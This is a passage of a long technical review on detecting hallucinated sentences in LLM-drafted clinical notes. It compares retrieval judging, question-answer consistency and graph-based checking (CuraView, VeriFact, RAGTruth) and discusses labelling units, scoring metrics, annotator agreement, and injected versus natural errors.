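# Sentence-level hallucination detection in clinical documentation: retrieval judging, question-answer consistency and graph-structured evidence

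## Checking a clinical note against the patient's record

Hallucination detection in clinical documentation means finding the sentences in a note about a patient that the patient's record contradicts or does not support. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have recently begun drafting discharge summaries and visit notes, and their mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of the text. Researchers have three main ways of automating the check: fetching passages from the record and having a language model compare them with each sentence, putting the same questions to the note and to the record, and looking each sentence up in a graph of the record. In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) reported that the graph beat both text-based methods in a single test on 50 patients. The margin was large, about 0.2 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching errors without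 raising false alarms.

### The record and the summary

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital file, which grows from visit to visit. Under the US government definition in the eCQI Resource Center's *Electronic health record (EHR)*, it can include progress notes, diagnoses, medications, vital signs, lab results, allergies and radiology images. Some of this is in structured fields, such as a diagnosis code or a dose, but most is free text. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study from a London hospital group, puts the share at about 80%.

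When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician condenses the stay into a discharge summary. The US regulation on hospital records, eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, requires this summary to cover the outcome of the stay, where the patient goes next and the plan for follow-up. It is often the only document passed between the hospital and the next place of care, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Discharge Summary and Care Coordination* (2014). Its brief hospital course section narrates what happened during the stay and why. Clinicians in a hurry may read only that section (*A dataset and benchmark for hospital course summarization*, 2024), so a mistake there has a good chance of reaching whoever treats the patient next.

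A hospital physician quoted in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) estimates that writing one discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes. *What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why. Across some 110,000 admissions at a New York hospital, the average stay produced 19 notes with 1,061 sentences, which the clinician's hospital course condensed to about 18. Those counts leave out nursing notes, radiology reports and all structured data. Anyone checking one of the 18 sentences has to find the few relevant lines among a thousand or more.

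### How language models came to draft it

Adams and colleagues were also the first to set hospital-course summarisation as a task for software, which has to write a paragraph summarising a hospital stay from the notes made during it. By 2024 a research competition, "Discharge Me!", was asking entrants to generate both the brief hospital course for clinicians and plain-language discharge instructions for patients. *QUB-Cirdan at "Discharge Me!"* (2024) describes one entry.

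Commercial tools came at about the same time. In December 2023 Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of EHR software, offered its customers a drafting tool to test. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes that version as used at NYU Langone Health in New York. One model summarised every note longer than 500 characters. A stronger model merged the results into daily summaries, then into accounts of what had changed from each day to the next, and a final prompt turned all this into a draft. The tool worked in layers because the models could take in only a limited amount of text, and the layered summaries frequently got the order of events wrong. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a later version at a Dutch hospital in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written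 discharge summaries*. That version could usually take in a whole stay at once, but it received lab results and vital signs only where somebody had mentioned them in a note.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% the year before. Ambient documentation, in which software listens to a visit and drafts the note, was the most common use at 73%. In the same survey, 34% of hospitals reported generating "discharge summaries for patients", a phrase that may also cover patient instructions.

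Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct model drafts, but this may not be enough. Small and colleagues gave resident physicians ten minutes with each record and three minutes to edit a hospital course. Senior physicians, who did not know which texts had started as model drafts, still rated the edited model drafts slightly worse for invented content than the edited physician texts. In the pilot that Stanford University describes, physicians believed each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but the time logs showed a saving of at most three. Physicians presumably spent some of the difference checking the drafts.

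### An invented patient

An invented patient's record contains a diagnosis of pneumonia, a prescription for aspirin 81 mg, an order for warfarin (a drug that prevents blood clots) on day 1, a day-3 note reading "anticoagulation held", and a complaint of chest pain. A language model has drafted five sentences.

| | Draft sentence | Closest entry in the record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The patient received treatment for pneumonia. | Pneumonia | Supported |
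| S2 | The patient takes aspirin 325 mg. | Aspirin 81 mg | Contradicted |
| S3 | Warfarin continued throughout the stay. | Warfarin order, day 1; "anticoagulation held", day 3 | Contradicted |
| S4 | The patient underwent an appendectomy. | None | Unsupported |
| S5 | The patient had severe chest pain. | Chest pain | Unsupported as to "severe" |

The aspirin dose and the appendectomy are stock examples from *CuraView*. S5 resembles an error that Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. A hospital system tested a summarising tool on real patient records before launch, and one summary mixed up moderate and severe narrowing of a heart valve.

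### What counts as an error

S2 is wrong only about this patient. Many people take 325 mg of aspirin, so checking a textbook would not reveal the mistake. By contrast, a reader could tell that a sentence claiming warfarin cures pneumonia is wrong without opening the record. Ye and colleagues call errors against a source document faithfulness hallucinations and errors against established knowledge factual hallucinations, and they look only for the faithfulness kind.

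Other projects define errors differently. The labelling instructions in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) also count wrong medical facts as errors, but allow general medical advice. *AgenticSum* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids the labelling model to use clinical knowledge and makes the source note the only standard of truth. That rule seems hard to follow strictly, because even when the record is the only standard, reading it takes medical knowledge. For example, a reader can see that S3 conflicts with "anticoagulation held" only by knowing that warfarin is an anticoagulant, which the invented record doesn't state.

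An erroneous sentence in a clinical note can either contradict the patient's record or lack support in it, a distinction that comes from general research on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) treats a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the source. It separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the source's material, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the two more precisely, with intrinsic content contradicting the source and extrinsic content being impossible to verify from it. *CuraView* makes a similar distinction in its four evidence grades, where E1 is explicit support, E2 is weak support, E3 is no support and E4 is contradiction. For example, long-term use of the diabetes drug metformin is weak support for an otherwise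 unrecorded diagnosis of diabetes.

The distinction between contradicted and unsupported statements is less clear in practice. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) sorts statements into Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed. In its worked example, a draft attributes a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes give a procedure as the reason, and *VeriFact* labels the claim Not Supported. It labels a claim of vomiting, which no retrieved entry mentions, Not Addressed. These two labels match contradicted and unsupported. But it labels a history of cardiomyopathy Not Supported, even though the retrieved entries don't mention that either.

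When a sentence is flagged as contradicted, a clinician can look at the conflicting entry and settle the matter in seconds. When a sentence is flagged as unsupported, the search found no evidence for it, but the search may have missed something, or the sentence may be true and the evidence absent from the record. Chung and colleagues note that the physicians who wrote the original summaries in their data had talked to patients at the bedside and read notes from other units, and that the record available for checking included neither those conversations nor those notes.

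### Omissions

A summary can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on complaints about visit-note software in England. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication, though nothing it did say was wrong. Other notes contained false statements. One changed a result of "null demyelination" to demyelination, a form of nerve damage, and another recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had never brought up.

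Sentence-by-sentence checking cannot find such a gap, because it begins with the sentences in the draft. Deleting S3 from the invented draft removes the contradiction and any mention of warfarin, but the other four sentences keep the same verdicts. Finding omissions requires a separate tool that works in the opposite direction, from the record to the draft. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) takes facts from the record and looks for a counterpart to each in the summary. Because a good summary leaves out nearly everything, *CARE* (2026) counts a source sentence as omitted only if it is important as well as missing, so somebody has to judge importance. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, physicians' comments on summaries mentioned missing information 46 times but hallucinations only 5 times.

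### Retrieval, the LLM judge and three ways to check S2

Automated checking often uses retrieval and an LLM judge. Retrieval searches the record for the passages most relevant to a sentence in the note. A common technique converts each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the sentence's. Flat retrieval ranks passages by similarity alone and ignores how the facts in them are linked. An LLM judge is a language model that is given the sentence and the retrieved evidence and prompted to decide whether the evidence supports the sentence. The judge works only from the retrieved evidence, so if the search for S3 returns the warfarin order but misses the day-3 note, which never uses the word "warfarin", even a very capable judge may accept the sentence.

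For S2, retrieval judging (modelled on RAGTruth, a dataset of labelled model errors) would search the record for passages about aspirin, retrieve the 81 mg entry and have a judge compare it with the sentence. Question-answer consistency (modelled on QAGS, an earlier measure for news summaries) would generate a question such as "What dose of aspirin does the patient take?", get 325 mg from the note and 81 mg from the record, and flag the mismatch. The graph method first uses software to convert the record into a patient graph, in which typed relations such as "prescribed" connect entities such as drugs and diagnoses. It would then find aspirin in the graph, collect the dose and anything else connected to it, and give these to a judge. All three methods should handle S2 easily, provided they find the aspirin entry.

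### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers run it on sentences that already carry correct labels and count what happens. A flagged hallucination is a true positive (TP), a flagged correct sentence is a false positive (FP), and a hallucination that slips through is a false negative (FN). Then:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

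Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches. F1 combines the two into one score, which is closer to the lower of them. For example, *CuraView*'s precision of 76.5% and recall of 90.9% give an F1 of 0.831.

Prevalence, the share of sentences in the test set that are hallucinated, strongly affects a detector's score. The two rows below use invented counts for the same detector on two sets of 1,000 sentences. In both sets, it catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences.

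| Prevalence | Hallucinated, flagged | Hallucinated, missed | Correct, flagged | Correct, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 80 | 30 | 570 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 931 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

At 2% prevalence, three in four flags are false alarms, although the detector is no worse than before. High prevalence also makes crude methods look better. At 40%, flagging every sentence gives an F1 of 0.57. Prevalence in real drafts can be close to 2%. Ye and colleagues cite *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) as finding that 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated. When researchers make test data by writing errors into correct sentences, they choose the prevalence.

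## Choosing the unit, the labels and the test sentences

Precision and recall are proportions of items, so a researcher has to decide what counts as one item before scoring. The obvious choice is a sentence, which works when the sentence makes a single assertion, as S2 does. But a sentence in a real hospital course can make nine assertions, some right and some wrong. The alternative is to have a language model break the text into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each, and to check those.

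### Sentences or atomic claims

Chung and colleagues compared the two units in VeriFact-BHC, a dataset covering 100 patients at a Boston hospital. It contains two brief hospital courses for each patient, one written by a clinician at the time and one written by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from the patient's notes. The researchers split every text into sentences with an ordinary sentence splitter, and separately had Llama extract claims from it. This produced 4,182 sentences and 9,108 claims, or 13,290 statements in total. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) later revised the total to 13,070 to match the journal version of the study, but the figures below refer to the original 13,290.

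Instructions, questions, fragments and remarks with no clear subject can't be checked because they assert nothing. Chung and colleagues used a model to identify these and had a clinician review its choices. In the clinicians' own texts, 19.8% of sentences were of this kind, compared with 0.4% of extracted claims. Clinicians write in bullet points and note plans and doubts. A sentence splitter leaves these unchanged, whereas a model extracting claims tends to rephrase them as full statements.

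The 19.8% is only a limited argument for using claims, because detectors check drafts by language models, which are fluent enough that splitting them into sentences rarely produced an uncheckable one. It matters more for test data. *CuraView*'s test sentences come from hospital courses that clinicians wrote, so some may be neither true nor false, and the scoring would still treat them as correct.

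A better argument for using claims is that parts of the same sentence can need different labels. The draft with the wrong reason for intubation, Chung and colleagues' worked example, has 6 sentences and 30 claims. Its opening sentence contains nine claims, covering the patient's age and sex, a diagnosis, three symptoms and four past illnesses. *VeriFact* accepted seven of them and rejected the vomiting and the cardiomyopathy. A single label for that sentence would either reject seven good claims or accept two doubtful ones.

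Extracting claims also introduces errors. One draft listed several tests, including an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart), and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model matched individual tests to conditions and produced the claim that the echocardiogram showed no sign of orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. A heart scan cannot rule out that infection, and the draft had not really said that it did.

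How much a model extracts also depends on the model. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, had four models break down 2,168 notes from three hospital systems. On discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence, GPT-4o 1.30, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.98 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.60. The highest figure is 2.6 times the lowest. To find out whether the facts were right and whether any were missing, the researchers used two measures, in which one text "entails" another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second:

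Fact precision = extracted facts that the note entails / all extracted facts

Fact recall = sentences of the note that the extracted facts entail / all sentences of the note

On discharge summaries, GPT-4o had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 79.0%. Almost everything it extracted was right, but it missed something in about a fifth of the sentences. Giving more weight to sentences with more facts, and none to fragments, raised recall to 86.9%. Experts who read 20 decompositions closely judged only one complete.

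Missing claims are a serious problem for a detector, because the judge can't check a claim that the model didn't extract, and any error in it goes undetected. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably omit fewer claims. Still, a claim-based detector's recall means little unless someone has also measured how many claims its extractor omits.

People don't agree on what one fact is either. In *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021), three physicians counted the facts in short summaries. For one sentence about an 83-year-old diabetic woman who wanted foot care, their counts were two, five and three. Agreement on the various raw counts was poor to moderate, at 0.25 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ratios such as the share of facts that were correct, it was 0.87 to 0.90.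 A physician who splits text finely increases both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio changes little. This gives some support for reporting percentages of correct claims but little evidence about catching errors, since the physicians found just one hallucination in 40 summaries.

### From claims back to sentences

Clinicians read and correct sentences, so a claim-based checker needs a rule for turning claim verdicts into a sentence verdict. The natural rule is to give the sentence the verdict of its worst claim. A sentence is contradicted if the record contradicts any of its claims, unsupported if the record contradicts none but fails to support at least one, and supported only if the record supports them all. S5 splits into "the patient had chest pain", which the record supports, and "the pain was severe", which it doesn't, so S5 is unsupported.

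Under this rule, the choice of unit changes the apparent error rate. In the worked example, 3 of the 30 claims fail, and they fall in 2 of the 6 sentences, so the same draft has an error rate of 10% by claim and 33% by sentence.

The rule also compounds false alarms. Suppose a checker wrongly flags a fraction e of correct claims, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. It then wrongly flags a correct sentence containing k claims with probability

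1 − (1 − e)^k

If e, the false-alarm rate per claim, is 5%, a sentence with three claims is wrongly flagged 14% of the time and one with nine claims 37% of the time. The model-written hospital courses in VeriFact-BHC had a median of 28 claims and 8 sentences, so three or four claims per sentence is typical. A checker that looks precise when scored by claim can therefore irritate clinicians who see its flags by sentence.

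In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) therefore advise against treating claim-level scores as interchangeable when the texts were split into claims in different ways. Chung and colleagues warn that anyone who splits the VeriFact-BHC texts in a new way will need new annotations. *CuraView* avoids the problem by working with sentences throughout, but a sentence that is partly right still gets a single verdict.

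### How far clinicians agree

For each statement in VeriFact-BHC, three clinicians from a pool of 25 searched the patient's notes and chose Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. They did not know whether a clinician or a model had written the text. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. The table shows how often two clinicians chose the same label, first for all statements and then for those where at least one clinician chose a negative label.

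| Statements | All | At least one "Not Supported" | At least one "Not Addressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, model-written text | 88.5% | 34.0% | 31.1% |
| Sentences, model-written text | 84.7% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Claims, clinician-written text | 73.3% | 33.2% | 45.7% |
| Sentences, clinician-written text | 66.6% | 32.1% | 50.7% |

The figures of about a third are low partly because of how they are calculated. They cover only statements with at least one objection, which leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted. Three clinicians form three pairs, so any two-to-one split scores exactly 33%. But the figures would be far higher if clinicians usually found the same errors. Chung and colleagues also report 478 statements on which all three clinicians chose different labels. Together, these numbers mean that all three clinicians chose "Not Supported" for fewer than one in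 ten of the statements where any of them did.

Clinicians probably disagree partly because they find different evidence when they search the record. With S3, one clinician might find the day-3 note while two others stop at the warfarin order. The labels must also account for some of the disagreement, since the boundary between the two negative verdicts is vague. Clinicians in the study by Munnangi and colleagues had an easier task, deciding yes or no whether one given text entailed another. They reached a respectable agreement of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

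Researchers score a detector against a gold standard, a set of labels that they treat as correct. Chung and colleagues took the majority vote of the three clinicians and sent the 478 three-way splits to two more, with a further clinician to break ties. Voting removes careless slips, but if only one of the three clinicians found the entry that conflicts with a statement, the gold standard wrongly labels that statement as supported. A detector that correctly flags the statement is then marked as producing a false positive.

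An invented example shows how much label errors can lower a detector's scores. Of 1,000 statements, 50 are wrong, and the gold standard misses 10 of these and marks 19 of the 950 correct statements as errors. The gold standard is right on 97% of statements, yet a perfect detector, flagging exactly the 50 real errors, would score a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.73. The 88.5% agreement in VeriFact-BHC is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes mostly from statements that are plainly supported, while F1 depends on the ones that aren't. When two good detectors differ by a few hundredths of F1 against labels like these, label errors may explain the difference.

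### Verdicts, grades and error types

In VeriFact-BHC, a statement is Supported only if the record supports all of it. Not Supported covers statements that the record contradicts, supports only in part or fails to support, and Not Addressed covers those it doesn't mention. A contradiction and a slight exaggeration can therefore both be labeled Not Supported.

Ye and colleagues give each flagged sentence two labels. One names the type of error, of which they distinguish seven:

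- a wrong diagnosis
- a wrong drug, dose, frequency or medication status
- a wrong test result
- a wrong date, duration or order of events
- a wrong vital sign or other number
- a reversed yes or no, as when "no history of diabetes" becomes "history of diabetes"
- an invented fact

The other label is the evidence grade, which follows from a short sequence of questions:

1. Does the evidence conflict with the sentence? If so, the grade is E4.
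2. If not, does support for the sentence fall below a set threshold? If so, the grade is E3.
3. If support is sufficient, is it only indirect? If so, the grade is E2.
4. If it is explicit, the grade is E1.

The formula depends on a language model's answers to the questions. Software then rejects inconsistent combinations, such as labelling a sentence a hallucination but grading it E1, because only E3 and E4 count as hallucinations. The five sentences about the invented patient would be labelled roughly as follows.

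| | *VeriFact* verdict | *CuraView* grade | *CuraView* error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, treatment for pneumonia | Supported | E1 or E2 | None |
| S2, aspirin 325 mg | Not Supported | E4 | Medication |
| S3, warfarin throughout | Not Supported | E4 | Medication or time |
| S4, appendectomy | Not Addressed | E3 | Invented fact |
| S5, severe chest pain | Not Supported | E2 or E3 | Invented fact, if any |

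S2 and S4 are easy to classify. S1 is harder because the record has a diagnosis of pneumonia but no antibiotic, so the treatment is inferred from the diagnosis. S3 gets both the drug's status and the duration wrong. Ye and colleagues' formal definition allows a sentence to have several error types, but their detector assigns only one.

The schemes differ most on S5. VeriFact-BHC treats partial support as Not Supported, so S5 counts as an error. In *CuraView*, a judge could reasonably call the support weak and label S5 as E2, which passes it, or call the support missing and label it as E3, which flags it.

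So no grade in *CuraView* corresponds exactly to Not Supported. E4 is narrower because it covers only contradictions. E3 and E4 combined roughly match Not Supported and Not Addressed combined, except in cases like S5. Merging Not Supported and Not Addressed also removes a distinction that automated judges make poorly. On clinician-written text, the merger raised *VeriFact*'s agreement with the clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points. However, the clinician no longer learns whether there is a conflicting entry to look at.

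### How *CuraView* makes its test errors

A test set needs errors, and natural ones are hard to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a general hallucination benchmark, lists the usual reasons: they are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model and are expensive to annotate. At the rate of 1.47% that Ye and colleagues cite for clinical summaries, finding 200 errors would mean reading about 13,600 sentences. With three readers per sentence working at the pace of the VeriFact-BHC clinicians, this would take more than 1,600 hours in total. Many researchers therefore insert errors into correct text.

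Ye and colleagues took the hospital courses of 250 patients from the dataset behind the "Discharge Me!" competition. They used 200 patients for training and validation and the other 50, with 1,103 sentences, for testing. A language model first selected the sentences suitable for rewriting. A suitable sentence contains a checkable medical fact, would stay plausible with an error in it, and is neither trivial ("patient admitted") nor too complicated to control.

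The model then gathers the relevant evidence from the patient's record and rewrites the sentence to conflict with it, following the rules for one of the seven error types. S2, where the aspirin dose was changed, is a typical result. The instructions rule out errors that any reader would spot, such as a blood pressure of 500/300. The generator rewrites 40% of sentences by default, but users can change this ratio.

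Each rewrite has a record of the original sentence, the error type, an explanation of the change and a grade. These records are the gold standard, and no clinician labels the test sentences. The error type determines the grade, which is E3 for invented facts and E4 for the other six types. Sentences the generator left unchanged count as correct.

This takes little work, and the label for a changed dose is about as certain as a label can be. Labels are less certain in two places. The first is the sentences left unchanged. Clinicians who write hospital courses know things that never reach the notes, and in VeriFact-BHC their texts contain a larger share of statements unsupported by the record than model-written texts do. A detector that flags such a sentence as unsupported is correct under the definition of E3, but the scoring treats the unchanged sentence as supported and counts a false positive.

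The other weak spot is E4. The generator relies mainly on the full text of the discharge record, whereas the detector uses the patient graph. An error can therefore contradict the discharge text without contradicting anything in the graph. It is still labelled E4, although a detector that used the graph correctly would assign E3.

### The circularity objection

The same generator produced both the training examples and the test labels, so a high score might mean only that the detector has learned that generator's patterns. Ye and colleagues raise this objection and give three replies.

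The generator and the detector are separate programs. The detector receives the rewritten text and the graph, but has no access to the generator's records or the locations of the inserted errors. This prevents direct leakage of the answers, but the wording could still reveal them. A sentence rewritten by a model may differ in rhythm or vocabulary from the clinician's sentences around it, and a detector with thousands of training examples could learn to recognise the difference. Training on these examples raised the detector's F1 on contradictions from 0.554 to 0.831. Some of that gain surely comes from using the evidence better. Running the trained detector without the evidence could help show how much. If it still found many of the errors, it would be recognising rewritten sentences.

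They also argue that the labels rest on facts anyone can look up in the record, such as a diagnosis code or a prescription. This is a good answer for six of the error types, but it works less well for invented facts, where the label depends on something being absent from the whole record.

Finally, they compared a sample of the automatic labels with manual review and found about 97% agreement. They do not give the sample size, and they note that the figure does not measure agreement between human experts. They leave independent double annotation by experts for future work. The high agreement contrasts with the VeriFact-BHC results, where clinicians seldom agreed on which statements were wrong. Reviewers may have had an easier job here because a deliberate change to a dose is more clear-cut than most accidental errors. If so, the 97% suggests that the labels are reliable, but also that the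 test errors may not represent real ones well.

### Injected errors and natural ones

Ye and colleagues tested their detector on natural errors. They had Meditron-7B, an open medical language model, write discharge summaries for 25 patients, then ran the detector on the resulting 154 sentences. It flagged 45 (29%), and the mix of error types it assigned was very different from the mix in its training data.

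| Error type | Training examples | Share | Flagged in Meditron-7B text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 1,692 | 42% | 3 | 7% |
| Medication | 939 | 23% | 1 | 2% |
| Number | 374 | 9% | 2 | 4% |
| Diagnosis | 334 | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| Negation | 305 | 8% | 1 | 2% |
| Time | 210 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| Invented fact | 188 | 5% | 38 | 84% |

Ye and colleagues describe the training data as covering all seven types uniformly, but their own counts are uneven. They take the 38 invented facts as a sign that Meditron-7B tends to add material instead of altering it. They may well be right, but no physician checked the flags, and a detector will also report an invented fact whenever the graph lacks the evidence for a true one. Invented facts were also the type the detector identified worst in the main test, with an F1 of 0.11. If the 38 flags are right, the generator produced very few examples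 of the error that matters most in practice. If many are wrong, the 29% is weak evidence about Meditron-7B. Either way, the case doesn't show that a detector that does well on injected errors will also do well on natural ones.

BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) tested that question directly in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, though on notes of doctors' visits and not on hospital records. Each note is paired with a transcript of the conversation between clinician and patient. To build the Leave-N-Out dataset, they had a language model list the facts in the note and rewrite the transcript without a chosen number of them, N. They left the note unchanged. If the note mentions knee pain and the patient no longer does, the note now contains a hallucination. Medical scribes checked all 570 edited transcripts and corrected 428 lines. The method has an advantage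 over *CuraView*'s because the sentence being tested carries no trace of rewriting.

For the Natural Hallucination dataset, four models wrote notes from the transcripts, and clinical experts classified every statement as a hallucination, an unwarranted inference, a misunderstanding or no error. The errors are not entirely natural, because the researchers varied the prompts to provoke them. In Belikova and Rykov's terms, they fall between natural and synthetic. But nobody inserted them deliberately, which is the distinction that matters here.

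BN and colleagues then measured the correlation between each method's output and the number of errors in a note, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations.

| Method | Leave-N-Out (injected) | Natural Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, an existing metric that extracts claims and tests whether the source entails them | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
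| AlignScore, an existing metric based on entailment between sentences | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| One prompt asking a language model to count errors | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.06 |
| One prompt asking a language model to list errors | 0.13 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| Fact alignment: a language model extracts facts from both texts and compares the lists | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.11 |

FENICE scored highest on the injected errors but was close to useless on the natural ones. Asking for a list scored lower than asking for a count on injected errors, but slightly higher on natural ones. Fact alignment kept most of its score on natural errors, and the apparent drop is within the margin of error. A method developed on injected errors can therefore transfer to natural ones, but a high score on injected errors doesn't guarantee that it will.

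These results don't translate directly into F1, because a correlation over whole notes doesn't show whether a method flagged the right sentences. Even 0.36 is a weak correlation, accounting for about 13% of the variation in error counts. The researchers also found that their models often failed to break text into single facts, which led to undercounting. The study is good evidence that methods can rank differently on injected and natural errors, but it gives little indication of how large the change would be for any particular detector.

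*CuraView* would need a test like the one in *HalluPeer* (2026), which concerns errors in scientific peer reviews. *HalluPeer* trained its detectors only on injected errors. Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews without seeing any detector's output and found 20 errors, or 1.7%. Because they read everything, not just flagged passages, their labels can be used to measure misses as well as false alarms, though with only 20 errors, each one moves recall by five percentage points. Labeling the Meditron-7B summaries would be much quicker than reading over a thousand reviews. Three clinicians working at the pace of those in VeriFact-BHC could label all 154 sentences in about 19 hours of combined work.

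## Judging each sentence against retrieved passages

Retrieval judging is the simplest of the three methods to set up. A search fetches passages of the record that resemble a sentence, and a language model checks whether they support it. The method is also called "RAGTruth-style", which is a little misleading because RAGTruth is a dataset, and its detectors did not need to retrieve passages.

### What RAGTruth is

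Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six language models 2,965 tasks and collected 17,790 responses. The models had to answer an everyday question from three web passages, describe a restaurant or bar from its listing and customer reviews, or summarise a news article. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields then marked every stretch of text, or span, that the supplied material contradicted or didn't support. About 43% of the responses contained at least one. Each marked span has one of four labels:

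- Evident conflict: the text plainly contradicts the source, as with a wrong number or name.
- Subtle conflict: the text shifts the source's meaning, for example by using a term that implies a different severity.
- Evident baseless information: the text adds invented details.
- Subtle baseless information: the text adds an inference, opinion or common assumption that the source doesn't confirm.

Of the sentences about the invented patient, S2 (aspirin 325 mg) would be an evident conflict, S4 (the appendectomy) would be evident baseless information, and S5 (severe chest pain) would probably be subtle baseless information.

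Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, and a third reviewer checked the cases where they differed considerably. Two of the labelling rules carry over well to medicine. A statement that may be true but isn't in the source still counts as a hallucination, though it gets an extra tag. Reading an empty field as "no" also counts, which in a hospital would cover taking a blank allergy field as proof that the patient has no allergies.

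The researchers tried several detectors on 450 of the tasks. The table gives results for two of the detectors, first for deciding whether a response contained any hallucination and then for locating it.

| Detector | Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with a prompt | Response | 46.9% | 97.9% | 0.634 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | Response | 76.9% | 80.7% | 0.787 |
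| GPT-4-turbo with a prompt | Span | 18.4% | 60.9% | 0.283 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | Span | 55.6% | 50.2% | 0.527 |

GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models available, missed almost no hallucinations because it flagged so much. On the business descriptions, it had 100% recall and 64.3% precision, about the same as flagging every description, since 68.6% of those in the corpus contain a hallucination. A much smaller model trained on a few thousand labelled tasks did better overall. Both models found evident errors more easily than subtle ones.

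These results are now mostly of historical interest. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen methods on RAGTruth using three small models. Their own method came first, with an F1 of 0.741 to 0.769 depending on the model. TSV and ReDEeP, both from 2025, scored between 0.71 and 0.74. None of these beats the 0.787 from Niu and colleagues' 2024 detector, but the comparison is rough because Jia and colleagues did not rerun that detector. They also trained theirs on labels produced by their own matching rules, whereas Niu and colleagues used human labels. All three models have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a leading model of late 2026 would do.

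The matching rules do show what kind of error is easy to catch. They pick out names, numbers and noun phrases in a response, find the closest evidence for each, and compare the two by wording, meaning and numerical value. The numerical comparison is

Consistency = numbers found in both texts / numbers found in either text

For S2, the only numbers are 325 and 81, so the consistency is 0/2 = 0 and the error is easy to see. S3 (warfarin throughout the stay) has no number to compare, and "warfarin" shares no wording with "anticoagulation held", so only the comparison by meaning could connect them.

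### From a page of context to a patient's record

In the RAGTruth tests, GPT-4-turbo and the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B received each response with its complete source text, which averaged only a few hundred words. A patient's record can contain hundreds of notes, so a clinical version needs a search step, and most of the design choices concern that step. *VeriFact*, which Chung and colleagues built and tested against clinicians' labels, is the most fully documented example.

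The first step is to split the record into pieces and index them. Long pieces keep their context but are harder to match to one sentence because they mix several subjects. Short pieces match more precisely but can lose the context that shows what they refer to. *VeriFact* cuts notes into chunks of at most 128 tokens (about 100 words), looking for places where the subject changes. It then splits each chunk into sentences or has a language model extract atomic claims from it, and stores these "facts" in a searchable database. The extraction errors described earlier can therefore corrupt the evidence as well as the draft. When that happens, the judge cites a fact that isn't in the original note, and a reviewer can discover this only by checking the note.

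*VeriFact* indexes only notes. The aspirin prescription and the warfarin order in the invented record would probably be structured entries, so the search would miss them unless the hospital first converted them to text (for example, "warfarin ordered, day 1").

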